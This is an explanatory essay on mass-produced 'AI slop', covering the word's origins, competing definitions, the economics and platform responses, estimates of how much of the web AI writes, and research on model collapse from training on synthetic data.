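# AI slop: mass-produced AI content and its effect on future training data

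## What slop is, where the word came from and why it is made

AI slop is low-quality content that people generate in bulk with AI and publish without review to an audience that did not ask for it. It can be text, images, music or video. In one 60-second video, a ginger cat saves every coin for a ring, but his partner leaves him for a rich white cat with a stray third leg. He then throws their photograph to the floor with human fingers. The video had 186.5 million views, according to *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026), a study of how Reddit users talk about slop.

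Slop affects more than the people who come across it, because language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn largely from web pages. Programs called crawlers collect billions of these pages by following links from one to the next. Many developers skip that step and start from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages that a non-profit organisation collects in repeated snapshots. They then filter out menus, adverts, duplicates, unwanted languages and obvious spam. The remaining text is used for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The model predicts the next word of a text, and the training software adjusts the model slightly to make the actual next word more probable. This repeats an enormous number of times, and the model learns the patterns in the text, including its clichés and errors. Common filters select pages by how they read, not by who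 wrote them, so a fluent page from an earlier model can end up training a later one.

Training on AI text doesn't necessarily make a later model worse. AI text, meaning text that a language model wrote or substantially revised, includes careful work as well as slop, and people wrote plenty of bad pages without AI. Neither authorship nor quality alone is enough to establish whether AI text causes model collapse, the worsening of models trained over generations on the output of earlier models.

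### From insult to dictionary entry

"Slop" meant soft mud in the 1700s, food waste in the 1800s and later rubbish of any kind, according to Merriam-Webster's *2025 Word of the Year* (2025). It was an internet insult before generative AI existed. Li and Banks found the earliest use in archives of the anonymous forum 4chan in February 2010, and over the following decade posters there applied it to films and other culture they thought lazy and all alike. DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, programs that turn a written description into a picture, came out in 2022, and people began applying the insult to their output.

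In January 2024 the journalist Robert Evans wrote in Rolling Stone that "synthetic information", the subject of a panel hosted by the consulting firm Deloitte, was a fancy term for AI-generated slop. He did not define "slop", which suggests that the word already needed no explanation. *Word* (O'Toole, 2024), a posting to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, records that passage and a post of 6 May 2024 by the X user deepfates, who said that "slop" was becoming the term for unwanted AI content, just as "spam" had become the term for unwanted email. Two days later the programmer Simon Willison quoted deepfates approvingly in a blog post, *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content* (Willison, 2024). Willison popularised the word but did not coin it, and has said so.

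Cambridge Dictionary added the AI sense of "slop" in June 2025, and Merriam-Webster made "slop" its word of the year that December. The American Dialect Society voted it the 2025 word of the year on 9 January 2026. Zimmer (2026) reported in *2025 Word of the Year is "slop"* that the society's members had considered "AI slop" a year earlier, but by 2025 the "AI" had become unnecessary. Members also noted compounds such as "friend slop", in which "slop" means anything of little value produced in quantity, with or without AI.

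### What makes something slop

Willison defined slop by how people treat AI output. It becomes slop when someone generates it mindlessly and thrusts it on a reader who didn't ask for it. His example was a Microsoft travel guide that recommended the Ottawa Food Bank to tourists. Merriam-Webster defines slop by the product, as poor-quality digital material made with AI, usually in large amounts. An accurate article that nobody checked before posting is slop under Willison's definition but not the dictionary's. Willison's definition excludes a dreadful poem that a user requested from a chatbot and kept private.

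The difference matters in practice to people sorting training data. They can't reliably tell from a crawled page whether its publisher read it before posting it or whether readers wanted it. They can at least judge its quality from the text, if they have a way to measure it.

For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues asked 19 experts in writing, journalism, linguistics, language technology and philosophy to define slop and list its characteristics. Irrelevance came up most often, in nine answers, followed by factual error and repetition, in seven each. The team used the answers to build a taxonomy with three branches. Information utility covers relevance and density (how much information a text contains for its length). Information quality covers factuality and bias. Style quality covers structure, coherence and tone.

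Three professional copy-editors who knew the taxonomy then reviewed short answers to search queries and a set of news articles that mixed human articles with AI versions of them. The editors first judged whether each text was slop, then highlighted the faulty passages. They agreed fairly well on the passages, with 64% to 80% of one editor's highlights overlapping with another's, depending on the pair. But they hardly agreed on which texts were slop. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11 for the three pairs. Kappa tends to be low when a label is uncommon, but a measure less sensitive to that problem was still only 0.07 to 0.21.

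So trained readers can mark the same paragraph as bad and still disagree about whether the whole text is slop. But they called texts slop more often when the texts had more highlighted faults, and all seven kinds of fault helped predict their verdicts. Which faults mattered most also depended on the text's purpose, with wrong facts and poor structure mattering most in the short answers, and tone and padding in the news.

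Language models did badly at the same task. Shaib and colleagues gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini the editors' full guide. The editors had flagged about a third of the texts as slop, but the models flagged only 3% to 8%, and they caught at most 12% of the texts the editors had flagged. These models date from 2025 and newer ones may do better, but part of the problem is that the three editors disagreed with each other, so no model could agree closely with all of them. Simpler statistical classifiers did somewhat better than chance, but were still far too weak to clean a training set. They did best when they used only sentence structure, scoring 0.64 and 0.68 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

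Ordinary users also object to how slop reaches them, which no text measure captures. In the 516 Reddit posts and comments that Li and Banks analysed, people complained of misshapen bodies, broken plots, cruelty to cartoon animals and falsehoods, and of the recommendation systems that kept showing them such content. Li and Banks drew their sample from posts containing the phrase "AI slop", several of them in forums devoted to mocking it, so it is better evidence of what annoys critics than of what most viewers think.

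### Does anyone want it?

Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026), in *Why Slop Matters*, doubt that any definition will draw a clean line, and offer three features that typical slop shares:

- **Superficial competence.** The output shows a skill that would once have taken training, such as a photorealistic picture or a grammatical memo, with little substance beneath.
- **Asymmetric effort.** A short prompt replaces most of the work.
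- **Mass producibility.** The content suits a system of production and distribution that reaches a mass audience.

They then partly defend it. "People want more content than humans can supply," they write, meaning content that fits one person's tastes. Most such content would find too few viewers to justify the work of making it, so before AI nobody made it. Their example, which their critics quote, is a child who would love a video of their own father dancing wildly in his underwear. A video generator can make that video even though the father won't dance.

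The second half of the defence is about taste. In 1939 the critic Clement Greenberg condemned kitsch as formulaic and mechanical, a parasite on real culture. His targets included the songs of Tin Pan Alley, now known as the Great American Songbook, and Norman Rockwell, whose work now has its own museum. Kommers and colleagues think critics of slop may be repeating Greenberg's mistake, and that people can use even inferior material to express something that matters to them.

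In *Why AI Slop Matters, but Not Like That*, Nishal, Sax and Kieslich (2026) reply that the dancing father isn't slop by the definition given. The child makes the video for private amusement and means something by it, whereas slop is made for a mass audience and lacks communicative intent. This objection is sound. Kommers and colleagues do allow for personalised output if the method could mass-produce it, but on that reading nearly everything a video generator makes would meet the third condition. A defence of personal AI videos also has little bearing on the mass of AI content in public feeds.

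Nishal and colleagues argue that platforms create the demand they claim to meet, through interfaces built to keep people scrolling. Neither side of the debate offers data. A view count like the cat video's can't settle the question, because it reflects what a recommendation system showed people as well as what they would have chosen.

The dispute over kitsch is about where meaning comes from. Nishal and colleagues point out that if critics' past mistakes were enough to defend slop, they would defend spam and clickbait too, so slop must also resemble the things whose reputations recovered. They say kitsch borrowed from artistic standards that its audience recognised, and people discussed it together for years, whereas slop has no intent behind it and arrives too fast for anyone to dwell on. This is a good answer to the claim that slop has merit as made, but a weaker one to the claim that viewers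 can make something of it, since viewers do that whatever the maker intended. Nishal and colleagues also raise problems that the original leaves out, including energy use, the crowding out of artists and the father's consent.

### The economics

Some slop would exist whatever its merits, but there is so much of it because it is cheap to make. Suppose an item costs *c* to make and post, and has a probability *p* of catching on and earning *r*. Posting it is worthwhile whenever *p* × *r* exceeds *c*. Generative AI pushes *c* close to zero, so it is worth posting many items even if each has only a tiny chance of success.

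A hypothetical example shows how this affects quality. If one picture in 200 earns $100 and the rest earn nothing, the average picture earns 50 cents. Someone who makes one a minute earns $30 an hour. Spending ten more minutes checking each picture would cut that to under $3 an hour, unless checking made success many times more likely. When generation is nearly free, checking is most of the remaining work, so makers who skip it earn more.

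Recommendation systems also reward posting in volume. They show a new item to some users, measure likes, comments and shares, and spread whatever does well. A failed post costs its maker almost nothing, and each additional post is another chance to reach a large audience.

Facebook's image trade worked this way. 404 Media's *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From*, an investigation from August 2024, traced the site's strange AI pictures to people in India, Vietnam and the Philippines whom Facebook itself was paying. They learned the method from YouTube videos and from guides sold on the messaging app Telegram. In one video the instructor Gyan Abhishek scrolls through a page with 112,000 followers that posts almost nothing but starving people and disasters, and stops at a man being eaten by bugs. The picture had 700 likes within a few hours, and Abhishek tells viewers that it must have earned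 $100, since Facebook pays $100 per 1,000 likes. (At that rate it would be $70. People who teach such methods have reason to talk up the income, and the figure is better evidence of what drew newcomers in than of what they earned.)

Abhishek then turns to a page of houses shaped like roosters and giraffes, and explains that its visitors are mostly American. Advertisers pay more to reach Americans, so the same number of views earns more. This largely explains why people in South and Southeast Asia filled Facebook with images of wounded American veterans and Jesus in an Uncle Sam hat.

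The routine took little skill. A Kenyan creator told New York magazine about asking ChatGPT for ten prompts for pictures of Jesus that would get high engagement on Facebook, then pasting them into Midjourney. According to Gizmodo, makers posted dozens of images a day, sometimes every hour, across as many accounts as they could run, because steady posting might get an account invited to Facebook's bonus programme. When a 404 Media reporter opened a new Facebook account, six of the first ten posts in its feed were AI spam.

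The economics of written slop are the same, but it relies on search engines and adverts instead of feeds and bonuses. In March 2026 DoubleVerify, a firm that checks where online adverts appear, described a network of more than 200 websites that it called AutoBait. The operators fed templated prompts to a language model and published the resulting articles to earn advertising money. Crawlers find pages like these on the open web.

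### What platforms have done

For years the platforms encouraged the supply of slop. 404 Media notes that LinkedIn had built AI writing tools into its posting process before it changed course in May 2026. On 30 July it added a "Seems like AI slop" button to posts and withdrew a tool that rewrote users' drafts. *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes LinkedIn's product chief, Hari Srinivasan, conceding that slop "is hard to define and the definition changes". LinkedIn uses the clicks to help tune the models that rank its feed. *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn’s ‘seems like AI slop’ button* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than a million people used the button in its first two weeks. Srinivasan said that members were seeing 40% less of what LinkedIn classifies as slop, but nobody outside the company can tell how much slop its classifier misses.

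Other companies reduced the payout or the reach. Snapchat stopped recommending fully AI-generated videos in its Spotlight feed, but exempted videos edited with its own AI tools. YouTube terminated 16 channels with a combined 4.7 billion views. *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026) reports complaints from people who make videos without showing their faces that the crackdown penalised them too. In December YouTube also stopped paying for AI-generated music, according to *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music* (Hutchinson, 2026). These measures shrink *r* and *p* in the sum above, but platforms cannot return *c* to its old level.

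In July 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, launched an image generator and previewed a video one. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that these tools would greatly expand what people can discover on its services. But by December, Qué!'s *Meta, YouTube y el resto de plataformas declaran la guerra* (2026) listed Meta among the companies tightening their rules on slop. It reported a mix of compulsory labels, lost payments and reduced reach across the industry.

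All of these measures apply inside feeds that a single company controls, and no single company controls the AutoBait sites. Search engines can stop sending them readers and advertising networks can stop paying them, but a crawler can copy a page while it is online, and the copy stays in the archive after the site is gone.

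## How much of the web is written by AI

Pages in Common Crawl carry no record of who wrote them, so researchers have to infer from the wording which text is AI-generated. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports that Europol, the European police agency, estimated in 2022 that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 range from 10% to 74%. Most of that variation comes from differences in what researchers counted, but some remains unexplained.

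### How detectors work and how often they err

Detectors are programs that estimate from a text's wording whether AI wrote it. One of the two main kinds is the trained classifier, a model that developers adjust using examples of human and AI texts until it can tell them apart. Open Pangram, a free classifier from Pangram Labs, is a small language model retrained in this way. It scores each text from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI), and the user chooses the score at which a text is flagged.

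Predictability tests need no training on examples of AI text. Language models favour likely next words, so their output tends to be unsurprising to other language models. A test called Binoculars runs a text through two related models. It measures how surprising the text is to one of them, then divides by how surprising the models' predictions are to each other. A low result suggests that AI wrote the text. The division adjusts for unusual subjects, which would make a text surprising to a model whoever wrote it.

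Both kinds miss some AI text and flag some human text. Sensitivity is the share of AI texts that a detector flags, and specificity is the share of human texts that it leaves alone. If *p* is the true prevalence, the share of pages flagged, *q*, is:

*q* = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for *p* gives the corrected estimate:

*p* = (*q* − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

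If a detector with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98 flags 12% of pages, the estimated share with AI text is (0.12 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or about 12.8%. The two figures are close because missed AI pages and wrongly flagged human pages nearly cancel out. When AI text is rare, false flags far outnumber misses. If only 1% of pages contain AI text, then among 10,000 pages the detector catches 80 of the 100 AI pages and wrongly flags 198 of the 9,900 human ones, so about 71% of its flags are false.

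The correction also depends heavily on accurate error rates. If the specificity were 0.955 instead of 0.98, the same 12% flag rate would imply a prevalence of 9.9%.

### About a quarter of the crawlable web

The most thorough count so far is *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots dating from January 2019 to August 2026.

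The team divided domains into six tiers by PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the other domains linking to them. They sampled from every tier because a simple random sample would have contained few pages from the web's best-connected sites. From each snapshot they drew about 20,000 domains, including all of the roughly 900 in the top tier, and then drew pages from each domain. They reweighted the results so that each type of page counted in proportion to its share of the archive. They kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which was 58% of those Common Crawl had captured.

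The researchers ran Open Pangram on every page and Binoculars on pages containing English. To measure false positives, they used the 30 snapshots from before 2022, when there was very little AI text online. They had set Open Pangram's threshold to flag 1% of human texts in a test collection, but it flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages in these snapshots and 28.5% of the bilingual pages. The false positives clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates triggered the detector. To measure sensitivity, the researchers used collections of texts known to involve AI.

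They then fitted a Bayesian model, which starts from plausible ranges for the unknown quantities and narrows them using the data. The model estimated prevalence and the error rates together, and allowed the error rates to shift once, after 2021. It estimated that 23.6% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited (95% credible interval 22.9% to 24.4%). Prevalence rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

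The rise has been uneven:

- **Language.** Prevalence was 32.8% on English-only pages, 20.2% on pages mixing English with another language, and 17.0% on pages with no English.
- **Domain type.** It was 29.5% on .com, 20.4% on .net and 14.6% on .org, but only about 6% on .edu and .gov.
- **Centrality.** It was 11.6% in the best-connected tier, which includes WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% in the least connected.

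The two least-connected tiers, largely small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, hold about 70% of the pages and account for 79% of the increase since December 2021. These differences mostly remained in comparisons between groups with the same mix of other characteristics. The figure for pages without English is the least certain, because Open Pangram caught only 36% of the non-English AI text in the test collection.

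The uncertainty about the overall level is wider than the credible interval. Nobody can be sure that any page from after 2021 is human, so a rise in flags could mean that there is more AI text or that the detector is wrongly flagging more human writing, perhaps because people have picked up habits from chatbots. Visokay and colleagues assumed that specificity changed only once. In a small pilot they let it keep drifting, and the estimate at the end of the series fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed. Binoculars, the second detector, flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged in the latest snapshots, so the estimate rests mainly on Open Pangram.

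### Why other counts differ

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center ran the AI-text detector Open Pangram on 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots for *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026). It flagged 10% of the pages from July 2026. It flagged 35% of the pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled only English pages that the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025, one per website. They ran the longest paragraph of each through Pangram's commercial AI detector. By mid-2025, the detector classed about 35% of new pages as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

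Two marketing companies have published higher figures. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, from May 2026, covers 55,400 English articles and averages the results of three detectors. The share of new articles that were mainly AI-generated reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two years, and has stayed close to 50% since early 2025. Graphite's October 2025 study used one detector, and its estimates were 3.3 points higher on average. Ahrefs, a search-marketing company, tested 900,000 new English pages from April 2025, one per domain, and found at least some AI text in 74.2% of them (Law, 2025, *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)*).

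| Study | Pages counted | What counts as AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with enough text, any language, August 2026 | Written or edited by AI, corrected for errors | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | Written or substantially edited by AI, uncorrected | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | Same | 35% |
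| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, mid-2025 | Written or assisted by AI, uncorrected | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | Mainly AI, average of three detectors | 50% |
| Law | New English pages, April 2025 | Any AI text | 74% |

The age of the pages affects the estimates most. Much of the web predates ChatGPT, and removing old pages raises Pew's figure from 10% to 35% with the same detector and snapshot. The match with Dolezal and colleagues' 35% is partly luck, because the two figures cover different periods. Pew's figure covers everything published since late 2022 that was still online in July 2026, although only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date. Dolezal and colleagues' figure covers pages that were new in mid-2025.

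Graphite's figure is higher because it covers only articles, which companies publish in quantity to attract search traffic. Correcting for detector errors, which averaged under 2% in Graphite's tests, would lower its latest estimate only slightly, from 49.9% to 49.6%. However, those tests used articles written entirely by AI, not AI drafts that a person had rewritten.

Law's 74% is the weakest figure. Only 2.5% of the pages were entirely AI-written, while 71.7% were mixed, and a page could count as mixed with very little AI text. Between 28% and 39% of the pages were more than 40% AI, depending on how Law's breakdown is read, which is in line with the other estimates for new pages. Other detectors found far fewer mixtures in Graphite's sample, where GPTZero labelled 6.4% of articles as mixed and Pangram found AI-assisted text in 1.9%. Ahrefs built its own detector, and Law gives no error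 rates for it. If it often misjudges short passages, many human-written pages would be counted as mixed.

Graphite's plateau and the accelerating rise that Visokay and colleagues measured can both be right. Each snapshot contains a larger proportion of recent pages than the last, so the AI share of all pages keeps moving towards the AI share of new ones. That alone would eventually make the rise slow down, but so far it has sped up. Pew's uncorrected figures for .com pages show the same acceleration, from 4.7% in late 2024 to 6.6% in late 2025 and 9.4% in early 2026. Other kinds of page are probably now catching up with articles, which would fit the rapid growth on small-business sites. Site owners may also be rewriting old pages with AI.

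These studies are not fully independent of one another. Visokay and colleagues, Dolezal and colleagues, and Pew all relied on detectors from Pangram, and Graphite used Pangram for a third of its average. A blind spot in Pangram's models would affect all of them.

Pew also has evidence that doesn't rely on an AI detector. Among dated pages published since ChatGPT's release, em dashes rose from 5.8 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 11.2 in early 2026. The "it's not just X, it's Y" construction, also common in chatbot writing, nearly tripled. People can imitate these patterns, so the counts can't show what percentage of the web is written by AI, but they support the upward trend.

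### The gap between Pew and Visokay and colleagues

The two studies of the whole Common Crawl archive differ widely on how many English pages are AI-written. Pew found 10% and Visokay and colleagues found 32.8%, although both teams ran Open Pangram on snapshots a month apart. If Pew's sample includes bilingual pages, its figure is better compared with about 28%, which is still nearly three times as high.

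Timing can't explain this difference, because prevalence on English-only pages was rising by less than one percentage point a month. Detection errors explain little of it. About 1% of Pew's pages from before ChatGPT were flagged, and Open Pangram detected 72% of the AI-written texts in a large test collection. Correcting for both kinds of error raises Pew's estimate only from 10% to about 13%.

The choice of pages matters much more. Visokay and colleagues dropped pages with little text and Pew did not, so Pew's total includes many pages with almost no text for a detector to analyze. Visokay and colleagues calculate that Open Pangram would flag roughly 13% to 19% of all English captures if they kept the short ones. Pew's result of 10% is below this range, although they write that the range "brackets" it.

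Different thresholds probably account for part of the remainder. Pew Research Center counted pages scoring 0.2 or more, a cut-off chosen to match the results of Pangram's commercial detector. Visokay and colleagues probably used a looser threshold, since theirs flagged 4.5% of old English-only pages and Pew's flagged 1%. They also stripped out menus and footers before running the detector, while Pew used Common Crawl's plain-text version, in which any remaining human-written menus could lower an AI article's score. Together these differences might close the gap if the true figure is near 13%, but if it is near 19%, several points remain unexplained. Running both procedures on the same pages would show how much of the gap comes from these differences.

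### Supply and attention

These studies count each page once, no matter how many people read it. Streaming services can measure both how much AI music is uploaded and how often it is played, so music shows how far the two can diverge.

Deezer, a French streaming service, receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), an October announcement. These tracks make up more than half of all uploads on peak days. Gandon (2026), in a post to a web-standards mailing list, cites a figure of 18% for April 2025. Yet AI tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams, and Deezer judged up to 85% of those streams in 2025 to be fraudulent, meaning someone had arranged fake plays to collect royalties. If that proportion still holds, genuine plays of AI tracks make up as little as 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

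These numbers come from Deezer's own detector, and Deezer excludes the tracks it detects from its recommendations, which reduces their audience. A small share of listening can still reach many people. In *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026), 74% of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, but Deezer's data showed that 57% of people had some.

Something similar seems to hold for text. Graphite reports that AI articles mostly don't appear in Google's results or ChatGPT's answers, and Visokay and colleagues found the least AI text on the sites with the most links pointing to them. But crawlers also copy pages that nobody reads, so for training data, the amount of AI text published matters more than how many people read it.

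Good counts are harder to find for video than for text. In April 2026, Dolezal and colleagues called for studies of images and video as large as those of text. The channels that YouTube shut down had billions of views, but that total doesn't measure what share of uploads or viewing is AI-generated.

### What AI share does not show about quality

None of these percentages measures slop, because they count careful work along with it.

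Dolezal and colleagues tested whether the web had become worse as AI text spread. For each month in their sample, they calculated the share of AI text and several measures of content. They then checked whether the AI share and each measure rose together, using a correlation in which 1 means they moved together perfectly and 0 means they were unrelated. The researchers also asked American adults what they expected.

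As the share of AI content rose, pages became more alike in meaning (a correlation of 0.47) and more cheerful (0.56). AI pages were 33% more similar to one another than other pages were, and their average score for positive sentiment was about double (0.70 against 0.34). These patterns may partly reflect who uses AI. Marketing copy is cheerful and repetitive whoever writes it, and the comparison did not separate the effect of AI from that of the kind of page.

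The other measures showed no statistically significant change. Dolezal and colleagues found a correlation of −0.19 between AI share and factual errors, which is compatible with no relationship, although three-quarters of the people surveyed believed they were seeing more false information as AI text spread. They also found no clear change in links to outside sources or in padding. About 83% of people thought individual writing styles were disappearing. The correlation for this measure was 0.24, which is in the expected direction but too weak to rule out chance.

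The result on accuracy is weak evidence that AI text is harmless. The team used a language model to pick out up to five factual claims per page, and 50 people then each checked the claims from five pages. This covered at most 250 pages over 33 months, or fewer than eight a month, so a real increase in errors could easily have gone unnoticed. The style test was also crude because it only compared which three-character sequences appeared in each text.

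In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) set two detectors to flag 1% of older Wikipedia articles. The detectors flagged over 5% of new English articles. The flagged articles were typically of lower quality, and many promoted their subject or took one side of a controversy. AI may not have caused the lower quality, since people wrote poor self-promotional articles on Wikipedia before they had chatbots.

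## What AI text does to models trained on it

Model collapse comes from training each model on the output of the one before it. That output imitates the original data imperfectly, so errors can build up over the generations, even in very simple statistical models.

### A worked example

Suppose we take *n* measurements from a normal distribution, the bell curve that roughly describes adult heights. We calculate their mean and their variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. The bell curve with that mean and variance is the maximum-likelihood fit, meaning the one that makes the measurements most probable. We then discard the measurements, draw *n* new points from the fitted curve, fit a new curve to those, and repeat.

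Each fit tends to underestimate the spread, because the points in a sample lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. On average this shrinks the variance by a factor of 1 − 1/*n*, so after *t* rounds:

expected variance = (1 − 1/*n*)^*t* × original variance

With 100 points, the variance shrinks by an expected 1% each round, so after 100 rounds an average of about 37% is left. A typical run ends with less, about 13%, because a few runs in which the variance happens to grow raise the average.

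Rare cases disappear first. At the start, about one point in 370 is more than three standard deviations from the mean. If the variance falls to 37% of its original value and the mean stays the same, only about one point in 1.4 million is that far from the mean. In a language model, the rare cases are obscure facts, unusual phrasings and minority dialects.

Larger samples slow the shrinkage in proportion, so a million points would take about a million rounds to lose as much. But items that appear only a few times can still disappear, even from a large sample. If a fact appears once in a training set and the model reproduces it at that same rate, a synthetic set of the same size will miss the fact more than a third of the time, however large both sets are. A later model trained only on a set that misses the fact can't learn it.

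### The experiment behind the worry

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention with their 2024 *Nature* paper, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses information about rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

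The researchers used OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is tiny by current standards. They fine-tuned this pretrained model, meaning they trained it further, on a collection of Wikipedia articles called wikitext2. For each block of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the articles, the tuned model then generated the next 64. This produced an artificial data set as large as the original. The researchers tuned the next model on that data set and repeated the process.

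The team scored each generation by its perplexity on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Tuning on the real articles had cut it from 115 to 34. When later generations saw no original data, performance fell. The team reported the loss as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean that perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points or that it rose from 20 to 28. In *Position*, a critical review of this research, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) describe the curve in an earlier version of the paper as rising, then falling to a plateau 12.5% to 50% above the first model. When every generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

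The text itself decayed more strikingly. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled sentences about architecture. The ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Repetition like this was common, so the researchers penalised it, but perplexity then doubled.

The design was harsh in two ways. In the main run, each model learned only from its predecessor's output, and the team generated that text by beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so removes unusual wording before the next round of training. The team tested fine-tuning because they judged that repeatedly training larger models from scratch would emit too much carbon.

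### Replacing data or adding to it

New AI pages join the older pages on the web rather than replacing them, so Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared replacing the training data each round with adding to it in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). They pretrained small language models (9 million to 125 million parameters) on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. Each model generated a new set of stories as large as the original. The next model was trained from scratch, either on the new set alone or on the original stories plus all those generated so far.

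When new stories replaced old ones, the error on held-out stories rose in every configuration. When they accumulated, the error stayed level or fell. The accumulating models had more data, so the team also tried replacing the old stories with ever larger synthetic sets. Performance still declined, though more slowly. It declined faster when the models sampled at a low temperature, a setting that favours the likeliest words, which suggests that beam search made the Nature result worse. (The "real" stories were themselves written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so this experiment tests repeated copying more than the difference between human and AI text.)

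The team also proved a result for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of *d* inputs. Each round has *n* examples, and the labels include random noise with variance σ². The expected error after *t* rounds, beyond the unavoidable noise, is:

replacing: σ²*d*/(*n* − *d* − 1) × *t*

accumulating: σ²*d*/(*n* − *d* − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*t*²)

The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 rounds, the error is 100 times that of the first model if data are replaced, but 1.63 times if they accumulate. By round *i*, the newest batch is only 1/*i* of the data, so its noise adds 1/*i*² to the squared error.

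The proof assumes that the true relationship is linear, that the inputs are independent and equally variable, that every round reuses the same inputs and adds the same number of examples (at least *d* + 2), and that nobody removes the original data. If the training sets keep growing but contain only synthetic data, the error grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, reaching about 5.2 times the first model's error after 100 rounds. In the master's thesis *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) proves that collapse occurs for bell curves and linear regression unless the data grow fast enough or earlier data are kept.

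*Accumulating Data Avoids Model Collapse* extends the finding to other cases, including fine-tuned language models. But a limit on average error doesn't guarantee that rare features survive. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on accumulating pictures of faces, the error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses stopped appearing. Keeping all the data also means training each generation on more of it. In *Collapse or Thrive*, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) let data accumulate but trained each generation on a fixed-size subset, and performance declined slowly.

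### What a small share of synthetic data can do

In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025) present a theorem about training on a mix of real and synthetic data. They warn that as little as one synthetic example per 1,000 can cause collapse, meaning that "larger and larger training sets do not enhance performance".

Their setting is again linear regression. A share *p* of the *n* training examples is synthetic. The real examples follow the true rule plus noise, while the synthetic ones follow a slightly wrong rule plus noise, and *c*² measures how far apart the two rules are. When *n* is much larger than *d*, the error is approximately:

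σ²*d*/*n* + *p*²*c*²

More data shrinks the first term but not the second, so the error cannot fall below a certain level unless the synthetic share falls towards zero or the synthetic rule is correct.

The theorem's floor can be very low. If one example in 1,000 is synthetic, the floor is a millionth of *c*². At 10% it is a hundredth, and at 24%, the estimated share of archived pages with AI text, it is about 6%. If σ² and *c*² are both 1, the floor for one in 1,000 matches the ordinary error only when there are a million examples for every input. In the theorem, the synthetic examples also all share the same mistake, so adding more of them can't average it out. Text from many different models would behave this way only where the models make the same errors.

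Dohmatob and colleagues also trained language models with 124 million parameters on children's stories, varying the synthetic share from 0.1% to 100%. Even moderate shares made the models improve more slowly as the amount of data grew. The theorem predicts that improvement eventually stops in regression, and they forecast the same for language models.

So Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that error need not grow forever, while Dohmatob and colleagues proved that it may never reach zero. Both can be true. The floor also depends on synthetic data staying equally wrong, and that may change as models improve. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, analysed a simple next-word model in which each round mixes a share α of fresh human text with the latest model's output. With *n* examples a round, the error settles at the first model's error divided by:

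1 − (1 − 1/*n*)(1 − α)²

For large *n*, 10% fresh human text leaves the error 5.3 times as high as the first model's, and 50% leaves it 1.3 times as high. At 76%, roughly the share of archived pages without AI text, the error is 6% higher. That last figure is optimistic for the web, because many human pages in a new snapshot are old pages that earlier models were trained on. But if the training sets keep growing and the fresh share stays above some minimum, the error falls to zero, even though nobody separates human text from AI text.

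### Eight meanings of collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues examined 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse, which many authors never stated:

| Definition | Collapse means that |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic rise in error | Error on real data rises quickly and severely |
| Any rise in error | Error is higher than with real data alone |
| Unbounded error | Error grows without limit over the generations |
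| Vanishing variance | The output becomes nearly identical every time |
| Changed scaling law | More data no longer improves the model at the usual rate |
| Lost modes | Whole clusters of real data disappear or blur together |
| Lost tails | Rare cases disappear |
| Invented data | The model produces things that the real data would never contain |

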